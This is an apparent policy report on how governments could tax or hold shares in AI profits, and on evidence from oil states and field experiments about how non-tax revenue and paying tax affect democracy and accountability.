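Taxing monopoly profits could raise much more revenue, but these profits are hard to identify. Suppose investors put $100 million into each of ten AI startups. Nine fail, and the tenth returns $1,060 million. The winner's $960 million profit looks like an enormous windfall, but the investors as a group have earned only 6 percent. A 50 percent windfall tax on the winner would leave them with $580 million of their original $1,000 million, and they would not make such investments again.

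A cash-flow tax avoids this problem if the government shares the losses. The government would refund half of all ten investments ($500 million) and take half of the receipts ($530 million). The investors would put in the other $500 million, get back $530 million and still earn 6 percent. But the government would have to send large checks to failed AI companies, which would be hard to defend to voters and would invite fraud. Without refunds, a tax on rents becomes partly a tax on risk-taking.

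A rent tax also raises money only if rents show up as taxable profit. Gordon and Patel warn in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that windfalls are hard to capture in today's tax system and that real revenue may be years away. If AI monopoly profits came to 5 percent of GDP, a 50 percent tax would raise 2.5 percent of GDP, more than the federal loss from a ten-point fall in labor's share. The tax would raise nothing if competition eliminated those profits.

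### Tokens, computing power and robots

Most of the new taxes that politicians propose fall on a visible part of AI. A token tax falls on the small pieces of text or other data, often words or parts of words, that language models process and AI companies bill for. A compute tax falls on computing hardware or its use. Korinek and Lockwood sort these taxes by who is buying. A tax on AI services that households buy, such as tokens or robot cleaning, is a consumption tax. A tax on robots, chips or tokens that businesses use falls on production, and so discourages investment.

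The distinction matters because a tax on business use can change how companies produce. Suppose an AI system can do a worker's $100,000 job for $95,000. A 10 percent token tax raises its price to $104,500, so the employer keeps the worker. The token tax then raises no revenue, and the job costs $5,000 more than it would without the tax. The country is poorer if the worker could easily have found similar work elsewhere. Otherwise, the tax has protected a job and about $26,000 in federal tax on the wages.

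Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that when redistribution is expensive, it can make sense to discourage technology that replaces labor. Discouraging it works only while AI and people cost nearly the same. Once AI can do a job for $5,000, no plausible token tax would save the job.

A tax on AI or robots also needs a unit to count. Wamhoff and colleagues point out that the same prompt can produce different token counts in different models, and that AI companies choose the unit. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former CBO director, raised a similar problem with Bloomberg Government, asking, "What counts as one robot?" Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that a bill from Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, would tie a token tax to the unemployment rate. Casar told the New York Times, in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times* post, that companies'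 AI revenue would serve as a second measure to stop them from gaming the token count. That partly addresses the problem, but if revenue has to be measured anyway, it might be simpler to tax it directly.

These taxes would also have to be very large to replace taxes on wages. A ten-point fall in labor's share costs the federal government about $330 billion a year. A 10 percent tax on AI sales would cover that only if sales reached $3.3 trillion, or more than a tenth of GDP. Andrea Salinas, a Democratic congresswoman from Oregon, has proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on data centers' electricity. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, or 0.03 percent of federal revenue.

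A small tax can still be useful if its purpose is to reduce harm. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, list burdens that AI developers and users can shift onto others, such as environmental pressure on nearby communities. The economist Simon Johnson sees a compute tax as a possible way to slow automation, according to the Cato Institute, which opposes the idea. But as Gordon and Patel point out, a tax can't both slow AI a lot and raise a lot of revenue, so a government that pursues both goals may make little progress on either.

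### Owning shares

A government can also collect part of the profits as a shareholder. The amount depends on three numbers:

revenue ÷ GDP = public stake × (value of the companies ÷ GDP) × fraction paid out each year

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the best-known American proposal, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, in June 2026. It would require the largest AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their equity to a public fund. Wamhoff and colleagues report estimates that the fund would start with about $7 trillion and that its required payout of 5 percent would give every American around $1,000 in the first year. The payout would total $350 billion, or about 1.1 percent of GDP, which is nearly the revenue lost in a ten-point fall in labor's share. But it wouldn't replace that revenue, because the bill pays the money to the public as a dividend.

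The next table uses the same 5 percent payout to show what stake a government would need.

| Revenue wanted, % of GDP | AI companies worth 45% of GDP (about what the Sanders estimate implies) | Worth 100% of GDP | Worth 300% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 20% | 7% |
| 5 | Impossible | 100% | 33% |
| 15 | Impossible | Impossible | 100% |

Rich countries now raise roughly 15 percent of GDP from taxes on work. To replace all of it with income from shares, a government would have to own every share of an AI industry worth three times the country's GDP. A more realistic stake could supplement taxes but not replace them.

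A 5 percent payout is also fairly high. Norway's guideline for its oil fund is 3 percent, which would reduce the Sanders fund's payout from $350 billion to $210 billion. Many AI companies pay small dividends or none, so the fund would have to sell shares. If it sold 5 percent of its holding each year, a 50 percent stake would shrink to 30 percent in a decade, though the remaining shares might be worth more.

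How the government gets the shares matters at least as much. If it buys them, the price already includes the profits that investors expect. A government that borrowed $1 trillion at 4 percent and earned 6 percent on AI shares would make $20 billion a year, less than 0.1 percent of GDP, as a reward for taking risk. Buying shares is therefore mostly insurance, and Korinek and Lockwood like it because the shares would pay best in the futures where AI reduces wage tax revenue the most.

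Taking the shares raises far more. In theory, an unexpected one-time levy doesn't harm investment, because the investment has already been made. But according to *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah, 2026), the Sanders levy would also apply to later companies once they reached $200 million in annual AI sales. Their founders would expect it. A $2 billion startup near the threshold would stand to lose $1 billion in shares, which would give it a strong reason to stop growing, move abroad or describe its product as something other than AI. The bill would also force companies with other businesses to split off their AI operations, so that the public owned only those, and it is far from clear whether Google's search engine would be among them.

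The idea has supporters well beyond the left, though they don't agree on the terms. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund and Anthropic has called for national sovereign wealth funds, as Sanders noted in Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. President Trump ordered plans for a general sovereign wealth fund in 2025, and in June 2026 said he would meet AI companies about possible federal stakes, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*. The legal scholars who devised the equity tax want it to give the public a voice inside the companies as well as money, as they explain in the LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*. Governments would have to decide who uses that voice and on whose behalf, which is a separate problem from how much the shares would pay.

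### Could AI profits pay for a basic income?

Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, asks how productive AI would have to be for public revenue from its profits to pay every American adult $12,000 a year, which would cost about 11 percent of GDP. Nayebi assumes that no new jobs appear. If the government receives 14.5 percent of AI profits through taxes or ownership, a share close to the effective corporate tax rate, Nayebi finds that AI would have to be five to six times as productive as earlier automation. Raising the public share to a third would lower that to about three times. Monopoly also lowers the threshold because it leaves more profit to share.

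The first result can't be right. The budget condition in the model is

basic income ÷ GDP = public share × (1 − operating costs) × capital share

where operating costs are a fraction of AI income. With a public share of 14.5 percent and operating costs of 50 percent, the government would collect only 7.25 percent of GDP even if capital received all the income in the economy. Paying for the basic income would require a capital share of about 150 percent. Nayebi's formula for the threshold has no ceiling on capital's share, so it produces an answer anyway.

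The version with a public share of a third works if operating costs stay at 50 percent and the capital share reaches 66 percent. At costs of 75 percent, it fails too. The model is more useful as a lesson about ownership than about AI's abilities. At today's tax rates, AI profits would not fund this basic income however much AI progressed. With costs at 50 percent, the public would need at least 22 percent of those profits even if workers earned nothing.

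### When the profits are somewhere else

All these calculations assume that a government can tax the profits. An AI model is software, and a company can move the rights to it into a subsidiary in a low-tax country. Subsidiaries in other countries then pay that subsidiary to use the model, which moves their profit to the low-tax country. The staff, chips and customers can stay where they were.

More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 percent for multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If one of these companies books €1 billion of profit in a country that taxes it at 5 percent, about €100 million more in tax is due. The low-tax country can collect it first, through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect it.

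In January 2026, the countries in the OECD-led talks exempted corporate groups with American parent companies from those last two steps because the United States has its own minimum taxes. American companies still owe domestic top-up taxes where countries have them. But if an American AI company books profits in a tax haven without one, France or Japan can no longer use the global rules to tax those profits, though the United States can tax them at roughly 13 or 14 percent. Since so many leading AI developers are American, the exemption removes much of the protection other countries might have had against losing AI profits.

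Ireland has gained substantial tax revenue by attracting corporate profits. Corporation tax supplies more than a quarter of the tax its central government collects, much of it from American technology and drug companies. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the country's budget watchdog, found that three corporate groups paid about a third of all corporation tax between 2017 and 2021. If that still holds, nearly a tenth of the central government's tax revenue depends on three groups. Ireland has raised its rate for large companies to 15 percent through a domestic top-up tax, which the American exemption leaves in place, and it now puts some of its corporation tax revenue into two state funds. Other countries would find Ireland's success hard to copy because the profits it taxes come mostly from sales abroad.

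Countries that use AI but host no AI companies face the reverse problem. Suppose a retailer in such a country replaces $10 million of wages with a $4 million subscription to an American AI service. The country taxes income at 25 percent and profits at 30 percent.

- The government loses $2.5 million of tax on the wages.
- It gains $1.8 million on the retailer's $6 million in savings.
- It gets nothing from the other $4 million. If that were the taxable profit of a local AI company, it would bring in $1.2 million and turn the government's loss into a gain.

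A 15 percent withholding tax on payments to the foreign supplier would raise $600,000 and nearly close the gap, but many tax treaties forbid such taxes on services. UN talks on a tax convention, due to finish in 2027, cover this problem. Some countries have adopted digital services taxes on the local revenue of foreign technology companies, and the United States has threatened tariffs in response. VAT is safer, because it depends on where the buyer lives and applies equally to local and foreign sellers. But businesses can usually reclaim it, so it would raise nothing from the retailer's subscription.

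Poorer countries stand to lose a larger share of their tax revenue if company profits move abroad. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue*, a summary of OECD figures for 2023, puts corporate tax at 21.4 percent of tax revenue in Africa and 11.9 percent in the OECD. Multinationals pay almost 45 percent of corporate tax across the 135 jurisdictions in the data. African governments depend less on wage taxes than rich ones do, but they could still lose revenue if foreign AI services take business from the banks and telephone companies that now pay them tax.

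Data centers are easier to tax than software because companies can't move them once they're built, but companies can build the next one elsewhere. *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (Bragg, 2026) reported in November that Trump had floated a tax on American companies that build data centers abroad. Such a tax might keep construction at home, but other countries could respond with their own taxes.

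### The growth objection and the reply

ITIF's argument that taxes on capital would slow investment in AI applies much more to taxes on chips, robots and businesses' use of AI tokens than to others. The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* warns of slower innovation and weaker American competitiveness, and Bunn and Muresianu of the Tax Foundation say a token tax would reverse a long trend toward broader tax bases. Korinek and Lockwood, who expect far more disruption, also advise against taxing businesses' token use until AI absorbs most of the economy's output.

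The objection also has some force against ending write-offs only for data centers, as Wyden and Senator Mark Warner have proposed. Three Tax Foundation analysts told Leddy's readers that this could push construction overseas and that taxing the data centers' profits would be better. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute also worries about driving data centers abroad, but he would abolish their subsidies because he thinks demand is strong enough for companies to build them anyway.

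ITEP replies that its proposed reforms would be worth having even without AI. Wamhoff and colleagues compare the present with the Industrial Revolution, when the United States had no income tax to spread the gains and many people who lost their livelihoods didn't live to benefit. Gordon and Patel reach a similar conclusion from the budget side, warning that a narrow AI tax could create a "fiscal illusion" that Congress had solved a problem only broader taxes on capital income can fix. Ramzanali adds that the AI boom already depends on tax breaks, so the alternative to a tax isn't a free market.

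Modestly higher taxes on capital would probably slow growth only a little. If investors need 6 percent after tax, raising the effective rate from 15 to 17 percent raises the return a project must earn before tax from about 7.1 to 7.2 percent. Few AI projects are likely to have expected returns between those two figures. The larger danger is that if one country raises its rate alone, companies will shift their profits abroad, even if they leave their machines in place. Taxes on consumption and land avoid most of this problem, and ending the subsidy for borrowing would raise money and distort investment less.

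### What has become law

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these AI taxes. Wyden released a new version of the data center plan in October. *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers* (Bramwell, 2026) describes an excise tax and the loss of certain tax breaks, and *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (Senate Finance Committee, 2026) pairs the plan with help for workers. Wyden's party is in the minority on that committee. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

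States have moved a little further, with taxes on technology that aren't specific to AI. California's new budget extends the sales tax to downloaded software, which should bring in about $900 million (Stan, 2026, *California will tax downloaded software for the first time*). The governor of Illinois signed a tax on social media companies, based on their number of monthly users, that officials expect to raise $200 million (Cortright, 2026, *Illinois Governor Signs Budget, Imposing New Tax on Social Media Companies*). But the two most important recent changes in the taxation of AI profits, the permanent write-off and the American exemption from the global minimum tax, reduced what governments can collect.

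## What oil states show about revenue and democracy

Oil exporters are the closest thing to an experiment on what happens when a government no longer needs its people's taxes. Most statistical studies of these countries since 2001 have found that oil helps dictatorships survive. It is harder to tell whether oil also endangers democracies, because few of them were democratic when the oil money arrived.

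### Comparing one country with another

Ross ran the first careful test in 2001, on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He took democracy ratings from Polity, a dataset of scores for how countries choose their leaders and what limits those leaders face, and converted them to a scale from 0 to 10. He measured oil by fuel exports as a share of GDP. He then tested whether oil predicted a country's rating five years later, after allowing for its income, its Muslim population, its OECD membership and how democratic it was at the start.

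Where fuel exports were about 45 percent of GDP, as in Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait in the mid-1990s, oil lowered the democracy rating by about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals looked at least as harmful, while exports of food and other crops did no harm. But the result depended heavily on the Arabian Peninsula. When Ross allowed for anything else that might make its seven countries undemocratic, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 60 percent, though it remained statistically significant.

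Ross also concluded that oil does more damage in poor countries than in rich ones. In a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800, a new oil field that exports $10 billion a year would lower the democracy rating by 0.93 points. With an average income of $8,000, the loss would be only 0.16. The difference is mostly due to the model measuring oil exports as a share of GDP. The same $10 billion is 38 percent of the poor country's enlarged economy and 6 percent of the richer one's. By the same equation, a rich country whose oil exports reached 38 percent of GDP would lose as much as the poor one.

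### Comparing a country with itself

Ross's article reports in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when the analysis compared each country only with itself at other dates.

Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) challenges the link between oil and authoritarianism by focusing on the problem of comparing countries that differ in more than oil. Saudi Arabia had a powerful royal family before it exported any oil. Researchers who compare it with Costa Rica risk blaming oil for the monarchy and for every other lasting difference between the two countries, most of which nobody has measured. Comparing Saudi Arabia before and after oil avoids that mistake, because anything that stayed the same can't explain a change.

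Haber and Menaldo therefore collected data as far back as 1800. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reports that they plotted resource income against democracy over time for 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. Only eight countries tended to be less democratic when their resource income was higher. Nineteen tended to be more democratic, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. A larger analysis of 163 countries implied that an extra $1,000 of oil income per person would raise a country's democracy score by about 0.6 points out of 100 in the long run. This effect is tiny and in the opposite direction from the one Ross found.

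### How both comparisons can mislead

An invented example shows how the same history can support either side. Two similar countries have democracy scores out of 100, and one starts receiving oil income around 1975.

| | Score in 1975 | Score in 2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with oil | 30 | 40 | +10 |
| Country without oil | 35 | 65 | +30 |

The oil country was 5 points behind the other country before the oil money came and 25 points behind in 2000. If both countries would have changed by the same amount without oil, which nobody can check directly, then oil reduced the oil country's democratic progress by 20 points. Comparing the two countries only in 2000 would wrongly attribute the whole 25-point gap to oil. Looking only at the oil country would wrongly suggest that oil did no harm, because the country became more democratic as the money flowed.

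Andersen and Ross object that the 53 country histories can't show how oil affects democracy because they look only at states with oil. Those states did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but states without oil democratized further and faster. The objection is weaker against the analysis of 163 countries, which accounted for worldwide trends, so Andersen and Ross needed a second argument against that analysis.

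Following a country over time can also miss oil's effect if the country already had the lowest democracy score. A sultanate that scored zero before and after oil shows no change, even if it would have become more democratic without oil money.

### Who receives the money

The second argument is that there was hardly any oil to study for most of the two centuries the data cover, so the longer period is less of an advantage over thirty years than it sounds. In 1949 only four countries produced at least $100 worth of oil per person, in 2007 dollars. By 2006 there were 49. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies also kept most of the rents from oil outside the rich countries. Governments then renegotiated contracts and seized company assets, mostly between 1973 and 1976. One estimate that Andersen and Ross cite puts governments' share of oil profits at 50 percent in the early 1960s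 and 98 percent by 1974.

If oil supports dictators by giving them money, that effect should have begun around then. Andersen and Ross used Haber and Menaldo's own data to calculate how often countries became democracies in an average year.

| Yearly chance of a transition to democracy | Oil income below $100 per person | Above $100 | Above $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
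| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

At the later rates, a dictatorship with little or no oil had a 56 percent chance of becoming a democracy within those 22 years. The chance was 29 percent for a dictatorship with more than $100 of oil per person, and 15 percent for one with more than $500.

The middle column barely changes between the two periods. Dictatorships elsewhere, in Latin America, eastern Europe and Africa, began to fall at more than twice the old rate, while those in the oil states mostly survived. Oil seems to have helped authoritarian governments resist pressures that brought others down, more than it made countries authoritarian.

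The regressions show a smaller effect than the table suggests. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the new era starts after 1980, and by 4.7 points if it starts after 1984. The size of the effect isn't precisely known, since it changes this much when the starting date moves by four years. Andersen and Ross think their figures are too low because the model averages over all countries, including democracies, where other research suggests oil has no effect.

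They also can't prove that nationalization was the cause. Oil prices rose sharply in 1973–74 and again in 1978–79, so governments were taking a larger share of oil income while the total was also growing, and the data don't separate the two effects. Kristopher Ramsay (2011) isolated the effect of price by using natural disasters in oil-producing regions, which raise the world price for exporters elsewhere whose politics had nothing to do with the disaster. Ramsay found that the extra income made exporters less democratic. This strengthens the case that oil revenue is a cause of authoritarian rule, but it provides little evidence about whether the effect depends on who owns the wells.

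Even so, the timing suggests that oil endangers democracy when the rents reach the treasury, not merely when a country has oil. In the 1950s and 1960s, foreign companies earned large rents in countries whose governments received much less, and those countries became democracies about as often as others did. A country where private owners keep the rents may have other political problems, but its government still needs taxes.

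### Do taxes lead to representation?

The theory also predicts that taxes make governments more democratic. In the 2001 article, Ross found that a country that raised 10 percentage points more of its revenue from taxes on income, profits and sales scored 0.2 points higher on the 10-point scale a year later. The effect disappeared at two and three years. People seem to respond to a tax increase immediately or not at all, which is not what we would expect from a lasting bargain between rulers and taxpayers.

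*Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (Ross, 2004) tests two versions of the idea that taxes lead people to demand representation. People might object to taxes because taxes take their income, or they might object only when taxes rise relative to the government services they receive. Suppose a household pays $2,000 in tax and receives services worth $2,000. If both rise to $3,000, the household would demand representation under the first version but not the second. If only the tax rises, it would demand representation under both. Ross found support only for the second version. Countries tended to become more democratic when taxes rose relative to services, but not when taxes rose relative to income.

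On this account, a government with plenty of rents escapes pressure because it can offer services below cost. A government that lost its wage taxes before it found a replacement would face angrier voters, because taxes would be higher and services worse.

Both of Ross's tax studies relied on poor revenue data. The usual international figures had large gaps and often combined taxes on oil companies with taxes on everyone else, but testing the theory requires separating the two. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2014), in *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy*, used a new dataset that separates them and covers around 155 countries from 1990 to 2010. Their main measure is tax reliance, the share of government revenue that comes from taxes other than those on natural resources. It was 91 percent in Senegal and 22 percent in Nigeria.

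By one method, moving from Senegal's level to Nigeria's lowers a country's democracy score by 11 points out of 100 within a year and by about 80 points in the long run, roughly the gap between the United States and Kazakhstan. A second method, which estimates the relationship separately for each country and averages the results, puts the long-run drop at 14 points. Both methods show a decline, but the first long-run estimate is more than five times the second. The larger estimate is fragile because it divides the one-year effect by the small fraction of a country's score that doesn't carry over from the year before. If that fraction were 20 percent instead of 13, the 80 points would become about 55.

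The effect again disappeared in a simple comparison of each country with itself over time. The second method also can't show whether taxes encourage democracy or democracies collect more tax, and Prichard and colleagues found signs of both.

They are more confident about non-tax revenue than about taxes. High non-tax revenue was associated with less democracy in nearly every test, while the effect of taxes changed sign from one model to another. Dom (2018), in *Taxation and accountability in sub-Saharan Africa*, did find that governments there were more accountable when they collected more tax, mainly because of direct taxes. Income tax is a direct tax, and people notice it more than a tax hidden in prices. But rents may harm democracy more than taxes help it.

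*Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy* (Prichard, Salardi and Segal, 2018), the published version of the larger study, also finds that oil accounts for most of the effect and other minerals for little of it, because governments are better at turning oil into revenue. This contradicts Ross's early result for minerals. It also bears on the dispute about ownership, because it supports the idea that a resource affects politics through the money the government gets from it.

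### Dictatorships that last and democracies that fail

Anar Ahmadov (2014) combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil was associated with less democracy overall, though the strength of the link varied by region. This average can't separate oil's role in keeping dictators in power from its role in bringing down democracies, and only the latter directly threatens a country that is democratic today.

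In the 2014 working paper, Prichard and colleagues estimated the two risks separately. These are their results for a country that is at peace and has the average income of a developing country, about $2,670 per person.

| Non-tax revenue, % of GDP | Yearly chance that a dictatorship becomes a democracy | Yearly chance that a democracy becomes a dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 1.4% |
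| 20 | 0.4% | 2.1% |

The middle column falls by 90 percent. The last column doubles, but the increase is not statistically significant. The true risk in the bottom row could be anywhere from zero to about 5 percent.

If countries kept moving into and out of democracy at these rates indefinitely, those with non-tax revenue of 2 percent of GDP would be democracies about 80 percent of the time, and those with 20 percent would be democracies only 18 percent of the time. If the chance of democratic breakdown stayed at 1 percent whatever the revenue, countries in the second group would still be democracies only 30 percent of the time. So even if rents did not make democracies more likely to break down, oil-rich countries would still be far less democratic than others, much as Ross observed in 2001.

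Prichard and colleagues find that non-tax revenue stabilizes dictatorships but has no reliable effect on democracies. Jørgen Andersen and Silje Aslaksen reached a similar conclusion in 2013. These findings conflict with Kevin Morrison's claim that non-tax revenue stabilizes any regime.

The results for tax reliance are more worrying. A poor democracy that gets 90 percent of its revenue from taxes has an estimated 0.7 percent chance of breaking down in a given year, compared with about 7 percent for one that gets 20 percent from taxes. The difference is statistically significant in most versions of the model, but the 7 percent estimate is very imprecise. The analysis is based on 16 democratic breakdowns worldwide between 1990 and 2010.

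### Countries that were democratic first

None of these estimates is for a rich country, and in the same model higher income strongly protects democracy. At an income of $40,000 per person, the 7 percent risk falls to about a quarter of a percent a year, or roughly 12 percent over fifty years. If 90 percent of revenue came from taxes, the fifty-year risk would be about 1 percent. Both fifty-year figures extrapolate well beyond the data, since there is no long record of rich democracies that got four-fifths of their revenue from something other than taxes. Still, the model implies that rich democracies are fairly safe but that a drastic shift away from tax revenue would make them less so.

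Few rich, long-established democracies have produced a great deal of oil and gas, and doing so has not obviously harmed their democracies. Ross listed the 25 countries that relied most on fuel exports in the mid-1990s, and only Norway and the Netherlands fit that description. Fuel exports were 13 percent of GDP in Norway and 3 percent in the Netherlands, compared with 46 percent in Kuwait. Britain and Canada have also been large producers. Venezuela, a middle-income country, eventually lost its democracy, and scholars still disagree about whether the oil money or its decline was more to blame.

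Four surviving democracies are too few to settle much. If Norway, the Netherlands, Britain and Canada each count for fifty years, together they have gone 200 years without a breakdown. There would be a 5 percent chance of that even if the true risk were 1.5 percent a year, so a risk that high can't quite be ruled out. At that rate, a given country would be more likely than not to lose its democracy within fifty years. Rich democracies without oil have hardly ever broken down either, so there are almost no breakdowns to compare.

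The studies also measure a different change from the one many governments may face. Prichard and colleagues count corporate tax as tax unless it comes from natural resources. If a country replaced its wage taxes with taxes on AI companies, its measured tax reliance would not change, although most of its voters might no longer pay much tax. Only dividends from a public fund would count as non-tax revenue. The breakdown estimates also classify each country as either a democracy or a dictatorship, so they do not capture cases where a government keeps holding elections but becomes less responsive to voters.

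The evidence gives no good reason to expect that new non-tax revenue would end an existing democracy. It gives a better reason to worry that if something else ended democracy, the revenue would delay its return. At the rates in the last table, a dictatorship with non-tax revenue of 2 percent of GDP lasts 24 years on average before it becomes a democracy. The average rises to 64 years at 10 percent of GDP and to more than two centuries at 20 percent.

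## Whether paying tax makes people demand more of government

Comparisons between countries can't show whether paying tax changes how individuals behave. A fiscal contract works only if paying tax makes people more willing to attend meetings, file complaints or punish bad leaders. Researchers have tested this on individuals and towns, mostly in Africa, Indonesia and Latin America. People seem to demand somewhat more of a government when it takes money they regard as their own. The evidence is much weaker for taxes taken before the money reaches them, which is how most employees in rich countries pay.

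### A tax campaign in Kananga

In 2016 the provincial government of Kasaï Central, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, sent tax collectors door to door in the city of Kananga. Hardly anyone there had ever paid the property tax, because the government had enforced it only on a handful of commercial properties downtown. The government chose at random which of the city's 356 neighborhoods the collectors would visit, so *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel 2020) could compare otherwise similar places. The collectors registered property owners, wrote a tax number on a wall of each house and asked for the money on the spot. In the neighborhoods they visited, 11.6 percent of owners paid, compared with 0.1 percent elsewhere.

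The government also held town hall meetings and set up a drop box downtown for anonymous evaluations of its performance. The campaign raised the share of residents who attended a meeting or submitted an evaluation by about 5 percentage points, or 31 percent, which implies an increase from roughly 16 to 21 percent. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income, counting travel and lost time. These measurements came an average of eight months after the collectors' visits, and the effect showed no sign of fading.

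People who paid the tax took part no more than neighbors who didn't. If payment had caused the overall increase in participation, the rate among payers would have had to rise by more than 40 points. The people who took part more were those on the tax register, so being asked to pay seems to increase participation even among those who refuse. Weigel thinks bargaining explains this best, because people can use their refusal to pay as leverage. One resident said, "Erosion threatens our neighborhoods, and the government does nothing, so why should we pay?"

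Some people who had already paid, and so had given up their leverage, still came, so bargaining can't be the whole explanation. The campaign may also have convinced people that the government was worth talking to. Residents of taxed neighborhoods believed that the government collected more revenue and lost less to theft, and they held it more responsible for public services. But households that collectors visited several times took part no more than those they visited once, which is odd if the visits worked by making the state look capable.

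Weigel measured what citizens did, not whether the province governed better afterward. It was also the first time the state had asked most of these people for tax. ICTD, a research center on taxation in poorer countries, cautions that the effect might fade as people get used to paying. Nearly nine in ten owners were able to avoid paying, whereas employees can't refuse a tax that their employers withhold. If bargaining raised participation in Kananga, the result is therefore weak evidence about wage taxes in rich countries.

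### Losing money and earning it

Taxpayers might also demand more without any hope of a bargain, simply because a loss hurts more than a missed gain. Martin (2016), in *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability*, turns this idea into a model. People judge their situation against a reference point, which Martin takes to be their income before tax:

gain or loss = income after tax + public services − income before tax = public services − tax

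Suppose a government has $40 per citizen to spend and officials steal $10 of it. If the $40 came from oil, each citizen gains $30 instead of $40. If it came from a $40 tax, each citizen loses $10 instead of breaking even. Someone who feels losses twice as strongly as gains will mind the second theft twice as much. In the model, people punish officials when their anger, weighted by how much they enjoy acting on it, exceeds the burden of doing so, so taxed citizens will punish smaller thefts than citizens whose government lives on oil.

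Martin tested whether taxation makes people demand more of leaders by having 371 residents of Kampala, Uganda, play games in 2012 and 2013. One player, the leader, divided a fund between himself and another player, the citizen, who could pay to have the leader fined. In some games the citizen first received the money and then paid it into the fund as tax, while in others the money went directly to the leader. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Taxation and Government Accountability in Uganda*, taxed citizens insisted on a share about 13 percent larger than untaxed citizens did. The difference was 30 percent among adult men who earned wages, the group with the most experience of paying tax.

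The players may have believed that leaders should treat tax money more carefully. To check this, Martin had an untaxed observer decide on the punishment. An observer with that belief would also have punished leaders more harshly for misusing tax money. The observers punished misuse of both kinds of money equally, which supports the explanation based on loss.

Two events in Uganda in 2012 fit the pattern, though less neatly than results from a game can. Market vendors in the town of Lira, who pay fees for their stalls, dumped garbage in front of city hall because the town had stopped collecting it, and collection quickly resumed. Investigators also discovered that almost $20 million of foreign aid had vanished from accounts in the prime minister's office, but Martin found no reports of protests about it. The vendors might have protested even if they had paid no fees, because the garbage was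 rotting next to their stalls.

Martin's players hadn't worked for the money they lost. Sjursen (2023), in *Accountability and taxation*, added earned money in an online experiment for the Chr. Michelsen Institute, a Norwegian research center. In the main sample, 739 Americans played the citizen. A leader chose how much of a $2 fund to invest for both players and how much to keep. The citizen could then punish the leader by paying 5 cents to take away 50 cents. Sjursen varied whether the players had earned the fund through work, and whether they had received the money before paying it in as tax. The table gives the change in willingness to punish, in standard deviations (a measure of how much participants differ from one another).

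| | The fund is a windfall | The players' work produced the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Money goes straight to the leader | Baseline | +0.04 |
| Players receive the money, then pay it as tax | +0.13 | +0.19 |

Only the last figure comes close to statistical significance. If taxation had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 6 percent of the time. On average, citizens in the baseline group punished leaders who invested up to 30 percent of the fund, while those who had earned the money and paid it as tax punished leaders who invested up to 37 percent.

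Sjursen concludes that earning and holding the money matter in combination. The figures fit a simpler explanation equally well, in which each has its own effect and the two add together, since the separate effects sum to 0.17, almost the same as the combined effect. Holding the money seems to matter more than earning it. The effect of holding alone was 4.3 percent of the fund, not far from the 5.4 percent in Martin's experiment, although Sjursen's sample was too small to rule out chance.

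The leaders didn't respond. They invested an average of 64 to 70 percent of the fund in all four versions, and no more when spending earned tax money than when spending a windfall. For the theory to hold, citizens must demand more and leaders must give in, but this experiment found at most that citizens demanded more.

### Knowing how the government spends the money

A third explanation is that people learn about government revenue by paying tax. Someone who pays $500 a year in tax knows the government has at least that much to spend, while oil revenue can arrive without the public hearing of it. If ignorance about revenue is the problem, publishing the government's accounts might do as much good as taxing people.

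*Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler, 2013) reports an experiment on both motives with 1,863 randomly chosen people in Blora, an Indonesian district funded mostly by oil revenue and transfers from the central government. The experiment was part of a public awareness campaign in the months before an election for district head. One group paid a simulated tax and heard how much of the district's revenue came from taxes. The other paid nothing and heard how much came from windfalls. Within each group, some people also learned how the district had spent its money. Paler then asked participants about their political views and invited them to send a postcard about the government's performance.

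The tax treatment raised the share of people willing to monitor the budget by about five percentage points, and the share who used the postcard to express dissatisfaction by about six. It didn't raise the share who took part in the postcard campaign.

The spending information did much more to change opinions. It raised by 44 percentage points the share of people who thought the government was performing worse than they had believed. The effect was similar in both groups, so people who had heard that the money was a windfall cared just as much about its misuse as those who had paid the simulated tax. In an oil-rich district, a clear account of where the money went could therefore make people care about waste even without a tax. The tax may still matter earlier, by making people want to see the accounts.

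A team reran the analysis with Paler's own data and code and reproduced seven of eight claims, according to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a catalog of replications. This checks the calculations, but the team did not repeat the experiment with new participants.

### Telling people that the money is theirs

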